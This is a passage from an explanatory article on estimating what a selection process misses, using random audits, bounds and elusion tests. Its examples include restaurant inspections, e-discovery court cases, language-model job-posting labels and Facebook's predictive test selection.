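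The estimate can also be too high. If inspectors fix a fault as soon as they find it, customers have no reason to complain, and the overlap will be too small. The same happens if the team fails to match a complaint to the inspection record for the same fault. With an overlap of 6 instead of 12, the estimated total would be 300.

Small numbers make even a valid estimate rough. The 95% confidence interval for a share of 12 in 20 runs from about 36% to 81%. If 90 faults were found, the total could be anywhere from about 111 to 250, which means about 21 to 160 misses. This interval accounts only for chance variation, not for any tendency for the same faults to show up in both sources.

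### Limits on how different unchecked cases can be

A team without an outside total or a second source can still set a limit on the fault rate among unchecked cases.

| Assumed limit on the fault rate among the 9,000 unchecked cases | Most misses possible | Lowest recall possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1% |
| No higher than among checked cases (9%) | 810 | 10% |
| A third of the rate among checked cases (3%) | 270 | 25% |
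| A tenth (0.9%) | 81 | 53% |
| A thirtieth (0.3%) | 27 | 77% |

The team can rule out more than 8,000 possible misses by assuming only that the selector does no worse than random selection. But the guaranteed recall is still only 10%, and the team needs much stronger assumptions to raise it to a useful level.

The records can't show which row is right, so it can be more useful to choose a recall figure and work out what it requires. Recall of at least 50% requires at most 90 misses, which means a fault rate of at most 1% among unchecked cases. Checked cases would then have to be at least nine times as likely as unchecked ones to contain a fault. It is easier for people who know the field to debate whether that is plausible than to debate recall directly.

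Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of limit to evaluate a more ambitious policy, in which the model would decide whom to jail. This policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how often those people would have failed to appear. They first assumed the same rate as for released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by 42% without more failures to appear.

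They then made the assumption harsher. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the original rate for the share of defendants that the most lenient judges release, and multiplied it by a chosen factor for the rest. The most extreme version assumed that everyone the lenient judges would have jailed would fail to appear. Even then, the model kept 58.3% of its reduction in failures, for about 14% fewer failures, or 44.2% of its reduction in jailings, for about 19% fewer people in jail.

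The result is so robust partly because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the records show what those people did. Judges also release most defendants, so relatively few outcomes are unknown. A team that checks a tenth of its cases has far more unknown outcomes, and an equally extreme assumption would leave it with almost no estimated gain.

### Comparing two selectors without knowing what they miss

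A team that only needs to choose between two selectors may not need to know how many faults either one misses. Suppose an agency divides its 10,000 cases at random into two halves. In one half, staff use an AI score to help choose 500 cases to check, and they find 60 faults. In the other half, staff choose 500 without the score and find 45. The halves should contain about the same number of faults, so the staff without the score missed about 15 more. Recall is a third higher with the score, whatever the total number of faults. Recall with and without the score would be 86% and 64% if each half contained 70 faults, or 10% and 7.5% if each contained 600.

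Ben-Michael and colleagues proved a general form of this result in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a 2025 paper on which D'Amour wrote a commentary. If a trial randomises whether people decide with or without AI, the difference in errors between the two groups can be calculated exactly, even when some outcomes are unknown. The result requires that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it, and that the decision in one case doesn't affect another. In restaurant inspections, the first condition would fail if restaurants heard about their AI scores and cleaned up before the visit.

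If the AI has only made recommendations so far but would now decide alone, the comparison gives a range. Suppose a new model picks 1,000 of the original 10,000 cases. The team has already checked 700 of them and found 72 faults, but nobody has checked the other 300. Checking all 1,000 would therefore find between 72 and 372 faults, compared with 90 for the current selector. The range widens with the number of cases the new model picks that the current selector did not.

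Ben-Michael and colleagues also showed how a trial with two groups of human deciders can narrow this range. In D'Amour's loan example, lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them. Suppose an AI would approve 1,000 applicants in each group. In the group with strict loan officers, 500 of those applicants got a loan and repaid it, and 20 defaulted. In the group with lenient officers, 450 repaid and 150 defaulted. Because the groups are alike apart from chance, at least 500 of every 1,000 would repay and at least 150 would default, which leaves 350 uncertain. The lenient group alone would leave 400 uncertain, and the strict group 480. *The Selective Labels Problem* had suggested comparing the AI with only the most lenient deciders, which D'Amour notes gives a wider range.

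Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, look for a replacement that is better than the current algorithm whatever the missing outcomes are. They assume that the current algorithm is right about every case whose outcome is unknown, which is the least favorable assumption for the replacement. If the replacement still makes fewer errors, it would do so under any other assumption. They apply this to two groups of people at once and show how, whenever one exists, to construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in how often it flags them. They haven't yet published an application to real data.

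Their guarantee concerns the total number of classification errors, so a false alarm counts as much as a miss. Suppose a challenger keeps 700 of the 1,000 checked cases, including 72 of the 90 faults, and adds 200 unchecked ones. On the checked cases, it avoids 282 false alarms but misses 18 faults that the current selector finds, so it makes 264 fewer errors. Even if all 200 added cases are free of faults, it still makes 64 fewer errors overall, but it finds only 72 faults instead of 90. A team worried about misses would need to give them more weight, and the challenger might then lose its guaranteed advantage.

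The theorem also requires every kind of record to include some cases known to have a fault and some known not to. A selector that never checks low-scoring cases doesn't meet this condition. If known outcomes exist for every kind of record and Begg and Greenes's assumption holds, Liu and colleagues can replace the range with a single estimate.

When a range is too wide to settle a decision, the team needs more outcomes, and some would narrow the range more than others. *Hidden Tails*, which covers severe losses, calculates how much of the uncertainty each newly revealed outcome would remove. Ranking outcomes by that reduction divided by the cost of obtaining them shows where to spend a limited budget.

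## Random audits of unchecked cases

The most direct way to learn about unchecked cases is to check a random sample of them. This requires no assumptions about why the selector passed over a case, because neither the score nor anyone's unrecorded hunches can affect which cases are sampled.

### How an audit works

Suppose the team that found 90 faults in 1,000 checked cases can do 300 more checks. It first lists all 9,000 unchecked cases. The audit can't include a case missing from this list, such as a restaurant that never registered with the county. If the selector has several stages, the list has to include the cases that each stage removed.

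The team then draws 300 cases with a random number generator, which gives every case the same 1 in 30 chance. If an inspector instead tries to pick cases at random by hand, or the team swaps a case it can't reach for an easier one, the chances are unknown. If some of the drawn cases remain unresolved, the team can count them first as clean and then as faulty, and report both results.

The audit should use the same check that the first 1,000 cases received. The elbow-fracture study instead used phone calls for patients with a negative result and X-rays for the others. Ideally, checkers also don't know which cases come from the audit, since they may look less carefully if they expect to find nothing.

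Suppose the 300 checks find 3 faults, a rate of 1%. At that rate, the 9,000 unchecked cases would contain 90 misses, so estimated recall is 90 / 180, or 50%. In *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of how lawyers search electronic documents, Oard and Webber (2013) explain that this kind of estimate is unbiased. Over many draws it would average to the true rate, but the estimate from any single draw can be far from it.

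The team should therefore report an interval, and a common choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the fault rate at which 3 or more faults would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For 3 faults in 300 draws, it runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which means 19 to 260 misses and recall between 26% and 83%. This recall range is wide, but without the audit or any assumptions it was 1% to 100%. Four times as many draws would roughly halve the width of the audit's range. With 12 faults in 1,200 draws, recall would be between about 36% and 66%.

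### What a clean audit rules out

If all 300 drawn cases are clean, the estimate is zero misses, but the true number could still be considerable. When a share p of the unchecked cases contain a fault, the chance that n draws find none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random audit of 300 unchecked cases finds no faults, we can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate among unchecked cases is at most about 1%. That rate would still allow about 90 missed faults, as many as the checks found, so recall could be as low as 50%. The three worlds in the first table all produced the same 90 faults, and comparing them shows how much such an audit can distinguish.

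| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 9,000 unchecked cases | 9 | 90 | 270 |
| Recall | 91% | 50% | 25% |
| Faults that 300 random draws find, on average | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that 300 random draws find none | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |

A clean audit practically excludes world C and makes world B unlikely. Showing that the selector is as good as in world A takes far more draws. Ruling out 9 or more misses takes about 2,550 clean draws, more than twice as many checks as the selector made. The 3/n rule gives a higher figure, 3,000, because it doesn't account for the audit using up a large part of the list. If 9 of the 9,000 cases contain a fault, the chance that 2,550 draws include none of them is about (1 − 2,550/9,000)⁹, or 5%. Even in world A, an audit of this size would usually find two or three faults, and the team would have to report an interval instead.

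The same bound on the rate can allow very different numbers of misses. If 300 clean draws came from 900,000 unchecked cases instead of 9,000, they would still put the rate below 1%, but there could be up to about 9,000 misses.

The bound also assumes that the team reports its first audit. In world B, about 1 in 20 samples of 300 is clean, so a team that discards disappointing samples and draws again will eventually get a clean one.

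### Unequal chances and weights

The team doesn't have to give every case the same chance. It can divide the unchecked cases into groups, called strata, and draw from some more heavily than others, as the IRS does with its research audits. To scale up, it weights each fault by the inverse of its chance of being drawn:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of being drawn), over all faults the audit finds

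Begg and Greenes's correction uses the same kind of weights, but it estimates each case's chance of being checked from what doctors did, whereas an audit team sets that chance itself.

Suppose 1,000 of the unchecked cases scored just below the cutoff for a check, and the team samples 200 of these and 200 of the other unchecked cases.

| | Just below the cutoff | All other unchecked cases |
|---|---|---|
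| Cases | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Draws | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of being drawn | 1 in 5 | 1 in 40 |
| Faults found | 6 | 1 |
| Estimated misses | 6 × 5 = 30 | 1 × 40 = 40 |

The weighted estimate is 70 misses. Without weights, 7 faults in 400 draws would scale up to about 158, because the sample contains too many cases from near the cutoff. The estimate is uncertain mainly because the 200 draws from the large group found only one fault, which is compatible with anything from 1 to 220 misses in that group.

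A rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman sets the number of draws in each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by how much results vary within it, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a fault rate p. With rates of 3% and 0.5%, the products are about 171 for the small group and 564 for the large one, so roughly three quarters of the 400 draws should go to the large group. The team would find fewer faults that way but estimate their total more precisely.

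Neyman's rule needs rough estimates of the rates, which usually come from a small pilot audit. If the pilot finds no faults in a group, the formula gives that group no further draws, even though its true rate is still unknown. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, avoids this by using the 3/n bound in place of zero. He used a language model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, then audited 650 of them. The largest group contained 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged as remote and that had no remote-work keyword. After the first rounds, each posting read from this group represented about 300 others, and the upper bound on the group's share of remote jobs was 3.3%, or about 940 postings. Further draws brought the number read to 336, and none was remote, which lowered the bound to 0.9%, or about 250 postings.

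### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose a check detects a share s of real faults and raises a false alarm on a share f of clean cases. If the true fault rate is p, the audit will on average show a rate of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the check detects 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm, an audit in world C would on average estimate 216 misses instead of 270. The upper bound on the fault rate from 300 clean draws would also rise from 1% to 1.25% (1% / 0.8), which is about 112 misses instead of 90.

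False alarms can do more damage because clean cases are so numerous. If the same check also raises a false alarm on 1% of clean cases, an audit in world A would find apparent faults in about 1.1% of cases. The estimate would then be 97 misses when there are only 9, and recall would appear to be 48% instead of 91%. A team that knows s and f can solve the formula for p, but when nearly all the apparent faults are false alarms, a small error in f causes a large error in p. It is usually better to have a second person recheck every apparent fault, since an audit finds few of them. Finding out how many faults the check overlooks takes more work, because someone has to re-examine cases that seemed clean.

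Farahat found both problems in the standard he checked against. He first treated employers' remote-work labels, recorded in a separate field, as the truth. But 86% of the model's apparent false positives were remote according to the posting's text, so the employers' labels were usually wrong in these cases. When a person read postings with the salary visible, the jobs they judged to be remote tracked pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden. This suggests that what readers see can influence their judgments, but the comparison used only 200 postings, and Farahat calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

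### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers have used such audits for years. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can request relevant documents from the other, which may have to search millions of emails. The searching side usually selects documents with keywords or a trained classifier, and reviewers read only those. Lawyers call the unselected documents the null set. An elusion test is a random audit of the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of null-set documents that are relevant. A relevant document is the "fault" here, and one left in the null set is a miss.

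A 1985 study by Blair and Maron showed why lawyers' own judgement of their searches isn't enough. They asked lawyers and paralegals to search the documents of a real case until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Oard and Webber recount that a sample of the documents left unretrieved implied that recall was only about 20%. Yet 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, according to Grossman and Cormack (2020). In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, they warn that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall.

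In August 2018, Judge Iain Johnston of the federal court for northern Illinois ordered an elusion test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, which meant checking a random sample of the documents that the search had not returned. The two sides had agreed on keywords but not on whether to look for relevant documents that the keywords missed. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018), an account of the opinion by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, explains his reasoning. A party has to certify that it made a reasonable inquiry, and Johnston held that this includes testing the search as well as reading its results, though he did not expect perfection. He also had to find that the cost was proportionate to the case, and he might have decided differently if the searching party had shown that the test would be an undue burden. Any relevant document in the sample would go to the other side,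 which could then ask for further searches.

Johnston required a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%. Oard and Webber explain that a sample of 2,399 documents is always enough to meet this standard, which is why search protocols often use that number. The margin limits only the uncertainty of the estimated rate and doesn't set an acceptable rate. In a null set of 600,000 documents, two percentage points is 12,000 documents. When relevant documents are rare, the interval is much narrower than two points in either direction, but it can still cover a wide range in the number of missed documents.

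### Two documents in a sample of 2,397

In 2023, the same court considered the result of such a test in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case. After long disputes about its email searches, Deal Genius had agreed to repeat some of them and then test the null set. The repeated searches produced 54 documents. The null set contained 590,706 documents, and a random sample of 2,397 of them turned up two more relevant ones.

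O2COOL asked for an additional search of the null set. Deal Genius ran it, found 28 documents, judged them all relevant and handed them over. O2COOL then asked for a broader search, which matched 18 documents, or 50 with attachments and related messages. Deal Genius refused to review these. It argued that the new search was unrelated to the two documents from the sample, that O2COOL could have asked for this material before the main period for collecting evidence closed, and that O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline for raising problems with the test. O2COOL replied that the search was directly related to the two documents, and that it hadn't asked earlier because Deal Genius had given it inaccurate counts of search results. Deal Genius denied giving inaccurate counts.

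The dispute went to Philip Favro, a special master whom the court had appointed to settle such questions. His *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* required Deal Genius to review the 50 documents and produce the relevant ones. His main reasons were legal rather than statistical. Deal Genius had not disputed that the documents were relevant, reading 50 of them was hardly a burden, and it had given up the right to rely on the deadline by running the first additional search without objecting to its timing.

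But Favro also considered the elusion test, in which two of the 2,397 sampled documents were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. The null set had by then grown to 662,502 documents, and he estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. The 95% interval is wide, running from about 60 to 1,780 documents for the original null set.

The 28 documents from the first additional search are only weak evidence against the test's reliability. Favro thought they raised questions about it because the sample had contained none of them, but the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had about an 89% chance of missing all 28. If roughly 500 relevant documents remained, it is also not surprising that a well-chosen search found 28 of them.

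His other objection is stronger. Deal Genius had exported two employees' entire mailboxes, although the court had ordered a review of only about four years of email, so the null set may have contained hundreds of thousands of messages from outside that period. Adding irrelevant documents to a null set lowers the elusion rate without reducing the number of misses. It also makes a sample of a given size less informative, because fewer of the sampled documents are likely to be relevant. Favro concluded that the 0.08% figure could be misleading and was not enough on its own to determine whether further searches were necessary.

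### Low elusion with poor recall

Working out recall from an elusion rate also requires the size of the null set and the number of relevant documents that the search found:

recall = found / (found + elusion rate × size of the null set)

Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant, and a search finds 2,000 of them and leaves 8,000 among 990,000 discarded documents. Recall is only 20%, even though the elusion rate is just 0.8%. A search that retrieved nothing would have an elusion rate of 1%. Favro gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In this collection, even the search that retrieved nothing would meet that benchmark.

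In the Deal Genius case, if the original null set contained about 490 misses, the 54 documents from the repeated searches would give a recall of about 10%. But Deal Genius had also produced well over 2,000 documents after earlier complaints about its searches. Counting those would raise recall above 80% without changing the elusion rate. The lower figure is relevant if the court wants to evaluate the repeated searches, and the higher one if it wants to evaluate everything Deal Genius has handed over.

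Hunton Andrews Kurth make a similar point about the Rockford test. A low elusion rate can be reassuring in one collection but a warning in another where relevant documents are rare. They add that the rate doesn't show whether the missed documents matter. Missing a hundred copies of a routine newsletter may be less important than missing one email that proves a party knew about a patent.

Even when recall is calculated correctly, it can be too high if reviewers misjudged documents they read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other 4 million. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contained 40 relevant ones, which scales up to 80,000 missed documents and a recall of 250,000 / 330,000,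 or 76%.

But suppose samples of the documents that reviewers had read showed that 10% of those marked relevant were not, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant. Then the reviewers would have correctly identified 225,000 relevant documents, wrongly marked 300,000 as irrelevant, and never read another 80,000 relevant ones. Recall would be 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

The problem is real, although an error rate of 40% is extreme and the article's author works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs, who usually benefit from stricter tests. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which human reviewers correctly identified, on average, between 50% and 59% of the relevant documents. According to ACEDS, a 2024 comparison that Grossman co-authored found that elusion tests alone had overstated recall by as much as 36 percentage points (91% instead of 55%). In a study that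 the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, an elusion test gave 100% recall, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%. The classifier had discarded nothing relevant, as the elusion test indicated, but reviewers had read the missing documents and marked them as irrelevant.

In April 2025, the court in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion test and ordered a method that samples all three groups.

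Errors also accumulate when documents pass through several stages. Grossman and Cormack give the example of keywords, a classifier and reviewers that each find 70% of the relevant documents they receive. Together they find 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34%. An audit of only the documents the classifier discarded would miss those the keywords had already removed.

### Where to draw the sample

Auditing only the unchecked cases is the right design if every case the selector picked has already had a reliable check, because the team then lacks only the number of faults it missed. Restaurant inspections come close to meeting this condition. But when a model's label replaces the check, nobody has verified the flagged cases either, so the audit may need to cover both groups.

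Farahat, for example, used the model's labels to classify job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs pay. The labels gave a pay gap of about 9%, compared with about 15% after he corrected them with the audit. The model had missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. The usual test of such labels, reading some of the flagged postings, would have found little wrong, since about 95% of those were remote.

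The model also tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work once, further down, and to catch short ones that mentioned it near the top. The long postings were for better-paid jobs. Farahat tested how much this mattered by treating the employers' field as the truth, which gives a pay gap of 16.2%. The model's estimate was 9%, which fell to 8% when he corrected only its false alarms and rose to 16.5% when he corrected only its misses. When he kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about a third of the error remained. Most of the error therefore came from which postings the model missed rather than how many, and an estimate of recall alone wouldn't have shown this.

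Researchers don't usually have a second field to compare with, so Farahat tested whether a small pilot could have shown where the bias came from. He used the first 350 postings from his audit, which came from both the flagged and unflagged groups. Misses accounted for 91% of the bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%, so further draws should go to the unflagged group. The pilot relies on one person and one language model, whose readings matched on only about 70% of postings before they were reconciled.

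The result also depends on the labels. When Farahat added a rule that treated postings with no location beyond "United States" as remote, the model missed far fewer jobs. Misses then accounted for about half of the bias, and the recommendation from the pilot was to draw from both groups. Checking only flagged cases can be enough if misses are no more common than false alarms and the missed cases resemble the ones the model caught. Battaglia and colleagues corrected for bias this way with job postings in San Diego. They drew 1,000 postings, read the 26 that a classifier had flagged and found 9 false alarms. If both conditions hold, false alarms account for 97% of the bias, but testing the conditions would require reading some of the other 974 postings.

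A uniform audit can also mislead when a system acts on only a few of the cases it scores. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study models that predict how well a design, such as a new material or a set of training options, will perform. A team scores many candidates and picks the one with the highest prediction, which favours candidates that the model overrates. If the model badly overrates a share p of candidates, the chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates is one of them can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1% and 100 candidates, that upper limit is 63%.

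The error rate among selected cases can be far higher or far lower than the rate in a uniform audit, and the audit doesn't show which. Ma and Zhao trained two models in the same way to choose settings for a classifier. In random samples of candidates, one model overrated 24.7% and the other 25.2%. When each model picked the best of 1,000 candidates, the first model's pick was never overrated and the second model's pick always was. The models' errors were in different parts of the ranking, and a uniform sample contains very few candidates near the top.

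Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the selection itself by repeatedly drawing a pool of candidates, letting the model choose one, and checking only that one. By the 3/n rule, about 300 rounds without an overrated pick show that the model picks an overrated candidate less than 1% of the time. For pools of 100, a uniform audit would need about 30,000 draws without an overrated candidate to guarantee the same, because it would have to show that the model overrates fewer than 1 in 10,000 candidates.

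An audit needs many more rounds to show that the model rarely passes over a much better candidate than to show that it rarely overrates its pick. For pools of 100, about 30 clean rounds are enough to show that the pick is overrated less than 10% of the time. It takes about 3,000 clean rounds, with two checks each, to show that the pick falls well short of the best candidate in the pool less than 10% of the time. Ma and Zhao prove that no audit can do substantially better in the worst case.

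An agency that checks its highest-risk cases already knows the top of the ranking well, so it learns more by sampling the unchecked cases. But suppose the agency also lets the model choose 100 low-risk businesses to exempt from inspections for five years. A uniform sample of 300 from 9,000 unchecked businesses would include only about three of the exempted ones. To find out whether the exemptions are safe, the agency should sample the exempted businesses directly, and do so again whenever it retrains the model or the mix of businesses changes.

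## Telling a wrong impact projection from a wrong selection policy

It was hard to tell whether the forecast or the threshold for a visit had failed for the eight restaurants closed for vermin. In cases like this, a team can use a random audit to find out which failed if it has kept the scores for all its cases, including the ones it didn't check.

If the projection is right, the projected probabilities for a group of cases add up to the number of faults the group should contain on average. For example, 200 cases scored at 1% each should contain about two faults. The audit provides a count to compare with this number.

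### One audit, two claims

Suppose the team audits 900 of its 9,000 unchecked cases and finds 6 faults. Each audited case represents ten unchecked ones, so the selector missed an estimated 60 faults, and its estimated recall is 90 / 150, or 60%. This figure measures the selector as a whole, so the team needs the scores to find which part went wrong.

If the scores of the 9,000 unchecked cases add up to 9, the audit should have found about 0.9 faults. Counts of rare, independent faults roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finding 6 or more is

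1 − e^(−0.9) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9²/2! + 0.9³/3! + 0.9⁴/4! + 0.9⁵/5!) ≈ 0.0003

The projection is therefore almost certainly wrong about the unchecked cases. The selection policy may still be reasonable, since a team that expects only 9 faults in 9,000 cases has little reason to check more of them.

If the scores add up to 60 instead, the audit should have found about 6 faults, and it did, so the projection fits. The policy skipped cases that the team had predicted would contain 60 faults. Retraining the model won't fix that. The team has to do more checks, choose them differently or accept a recall of 60%.

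| Sum of scores for the 9,000 unchecked cases | Faults expected in 900 draws | Chance of finding 6 or more | What the audit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.03% | The projection is far too low |
| 30 | 3 | 8% | Unclear |
| 60 | 6 | 55% | The projection fits, and the policy left about 60 expected faults |

Six faults in 900 draws are compatible with about 22 to 130 misses. An audit of this size can detect a projection that is several times too low, but it can't reliably detect one that is half the true number.

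The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent. If one contaminated delivery caused all six, they are closer to one event than to six, and 0.0003 is much too small. The team can make the comparison more exact by adding up the scores of the 900 cases it drew, because a random sample can happen to contain unusually high scores. Adding up the scores also works if the team sampled some groups more heavily than others.

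The policy may still be right even if it is expected to miss 60 faults. The 1,000 checks found one fault for every 11 cases. If the unchecked cases all have about the same score, finding one more fault would take about 150 checks, and stopping may be sensible. If instead the scores place nearly all 60 faults in 1,200 cases at 5% each, it would take about 20 checks. The team should also look for unchecked cases that scored higher than checked ones. The forecast can't explain why those were skipped, so either the rule ignored the scores or the cases were skipped for some other reason.

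### Errors that cancel out

A projection can be right about the total number of faults and wrong about where they are. Suppose 1,000 of the unchecked cases are in a harbour district and their scores average 5%, which gives 50 expected faults. The scores of the other 8,000 add up to 10 expected faults. An audit of 900 cases would include about 100 from the harbour district, with 5 expected faults, and 800 others, with 1 expected fault.

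The audit finds 6 faults, as many as the scores implied, but none is in the harbour. If the scores were right, the chance of finding no faults in the harbour's 100 cases, at 5% each, would be about 0.6%, and the chance of finding 6 or more elsewhere, where 1 was expected, would be about 0.06%. So the projection is too high for the harbour and too low everywhere else. A team that looked only at the total would keep the projection, send more inspectors to the harbour and find few faults there.

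The harbour also shows why a small number of misses doesn't prove that a policy is good. The team forecast that about one check in 20 there would find a fault, so it should have checked the district. Skipping it did little damage only because the forecast was wrong too. If the team corrects the forecast but keeps skipping high-scoring districts, the next one it skips may have faults.

If the team had checked the harbour, it would have noticed this error without an audit, because the checks would have found fewer faults than the scores implied. An underestimate for unchecked cases doesn't show up in the ordinary records.

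The team should choose its groups before it sees the results. If it compares 20 groups, one will probably look wrong at the 5% level by chance.

Some projections rule out certain cases, which amounts to scoring them zero. A single confirmed fault among those cases proves the projection wrong, but only an audit that includes them can find that fault.

### How Facebook chose its software tests

Facebook's system for selecting software tests, from 2018 and 2019, had a projection with two parts. Each case was one test run on one code change, and a fault was a test that failed because of the change. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system worked. Developers submitted tens of thousands of changes a week to mobile app code, and each change could affect around ten thousand tests.

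For each change, the system used a dependency graph, which records which pieces of code use which others, to list every test that depended on a modified file, directly or through other code. A classifier then estimated how likely each listed test was to fail, based on features such as how often the test had failed recently, how often developers had changed the modified files, and how many steps separated those files from the test in the graph. The system ran every test that scored above a threshold, and it also ran a fixed number of the highest-scoring tests even if they fell below the threshold.

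The graph and the classifier together are the impact projection, and the cutoffs are the selection policy.

In Facebook's *Predictive test selection*, using the graph alone would have selected too many tests. According to the company's engineering blog, an average change to the mobile code would have triggered up to a quarter of all available tests, because many products share a few low-level libraries. Almost 99.9% of the tests selected this way passed.

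Machalica and colleagues measure a selector in three ways:

test recall = failing tests selected / all failing tests

change recall = faulty changes with at least one failing test selected / all faulty changes

selection rate = tests selected / tests listed by the graph

A faulty change is one that makes at least one test fail. If ten faulty changes break ten tests each, and the selector runs one of the broken tests for each change, it catches 10% of the test failures (test recall) but 100% of the faulty changes (change recall). Change recall usually matters more, because a developer can tell from one failed test that the change needs work.

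The two cutoffs served different purposes. Running the two highest-scoring tests was enough to expose 70% of faulty changes, but exposing 99.9% took up to 230 tests per change. Reaching 99.9% with a threshold alone would have meant running tests that were very unlikely to fail. For raising test recall, the threshold needed fewer test runs than the other cutoff.

### Learning runs as an audit

To measure recall, Facebook sampled close to a quarter of all changes and ran every listed test on each, including tests the selector would have skipped. Machalica and colleagues call these "learning runs". Facebook did them at off-peak hours, when it had spare machines, and didn't show developers the results. The engineers trained the classifier on about three months of outcomes and evaluated it on the most recent week, which was not in the training data.

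Based on these results, the engineers set the cutoffs to give a test recall above 95% and a change recall above 99.9%, with a selection rate below 33%. The system used a third as many test runs and half as many machines as running every test on the graph's list.

The blog post describes the 95% as the share of test outcomes that the model predicts correctly. That would be a much weaker claim, since a model that always predicted a pass would be right almost 99.9% of the time.

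Engineers can also use the learning runs to tell errors in the classifier from errors in the cutoffs. Because these runs include the result of every listed test, engineers can calculate what recall any other cutoff would have achieved. If another cutoff would have reached the target without selecting too many tests, the policy was wrong; otherwise, the classifier needs work.

Facebook automated a check of this kind. Each week, it trained a new model and checked whether the model met set criteria, such as a selection rate below 30% at a test recall of 90%. If the model failed, the system notified an engineer instead of deploying the model. Measuring how many tests the model must select to reach a fixed recall evaluates the classifier, regardless of the cutoff in use.

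### Errors that only the full run could expose

The learning runs could not show whether the graph had missed a test, because they ran only the tests on its lists. Machalica and colleagues also count a test as failing only if it is on the list. If a change broke a test that the graph hadn't linked to it, that failure wouldn't count as a miss, and measured recall could still be 100%.

Machalica and colleagues had a good reason to trust the graph. Facebook's build system strictly isolated pieces of code from each other, which they say guaranteed that the graph would list every test a change could affect. But they inferred this from the system's design rather than measuring it. Some tests relied on live production services, which they mention as a source of unreliable results, so code that was isolated during the build wasn't necessarily isolated when a test ran.

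Every few hours, Facebook ran all its tests on the latest version of the main code. This included tests that weren't on any list, so it could expose a gap in the graph. But the run tested several hours of changes together, so when a test failed, it usually wasn't immediately clear which change had caused it. A run with no failures didn't prove that every change was harmless either, because a later change could have fixed what an earlier one broke.

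Some failures in the full run had nothing to do with test selection, because two changes can each pass every test alone and still break something when developers merge both. Machalica and colleagues report that significantly more of the faults at this stage came from such combinations than from skipped tests. So the number of failures in the full run doesn't show how many faults the selector missed.

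To find out which part went wrong, engineers would have to rerun the failing test on each change in the batch, then look up the test in the records of the change that breaks it on its own. If the test isn't listed there, the graph is wrong. If it is listed with a score just under the threshold, the threshold is the likely reason it didn't run. A very low score is harder to interpret, because a test with a 0.1% chance of failing should still fail about once in a thousand runs. Engineers would have to compare the number of failures among many such tests with the sum of their scores.

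### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for instance because it depends on timing or a random number. In the learning runs, flaky failures were about four times as common as real ones. Facebook retried each failing test until it passed or had run ten times, and counted it as a real failure only if every attempt failed.

Other projects have similar or worse problems. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that flaky tests cause up to 84% of changes from pass to fail at Google and 99% at Chrome. In its analysis of JabRef, an open-source reference manager, over 90% of 1,065 test failures were flaky.

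Flaky failures are false alarms, and they can make a selector look better than it is. Machalica and colleagues trained a second model on data in which flaky failures counted as real. At a selection rate of 15%, it seemed to catch about 90% of failures but caught only about 70% of the real ones, so the engineers would have missed three times as many as they expected. If flaky failures were four times as common as real ones in this evaluation too, the model must have caught about 95% of the flaky failures, because (4 × 95% + 70%) / 5 = 90%, and so was good mainly at predicting which tests were unreliable.

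Retrying can cause the opposite error. If a change introduces a real bug that makes a test fail half the time, all ten attempts will fail only about 0.1% of the time. Facebook's rule would therefore almost always count the bug as flakiness, leaving it out of both the training data and the measured recall. Retries also miss some flaky tests, and Machalica and colleagues treat their estimate of unrelated failures as a lower bound.

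### Test selection since 2025

Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration*, describe a newer system at the company T-Technologies, called T-TS. It doesn't use a dependency graph. Instead, a model ranks all of a project's tests by their estimated chance of failing, based partly on how close each test is to the modified files in the folder structure. The system then runs the tests at the top of the ranking. On one large mobile app, the live results were:

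| | Share of tests run | Recall | Time for the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 100% | – | 202 minutes |
| T-TS, larger selection | 15% | 95% | 36 minutes |
| T-TS, smaller selection | 0.8% | 26% | 7 minutes |

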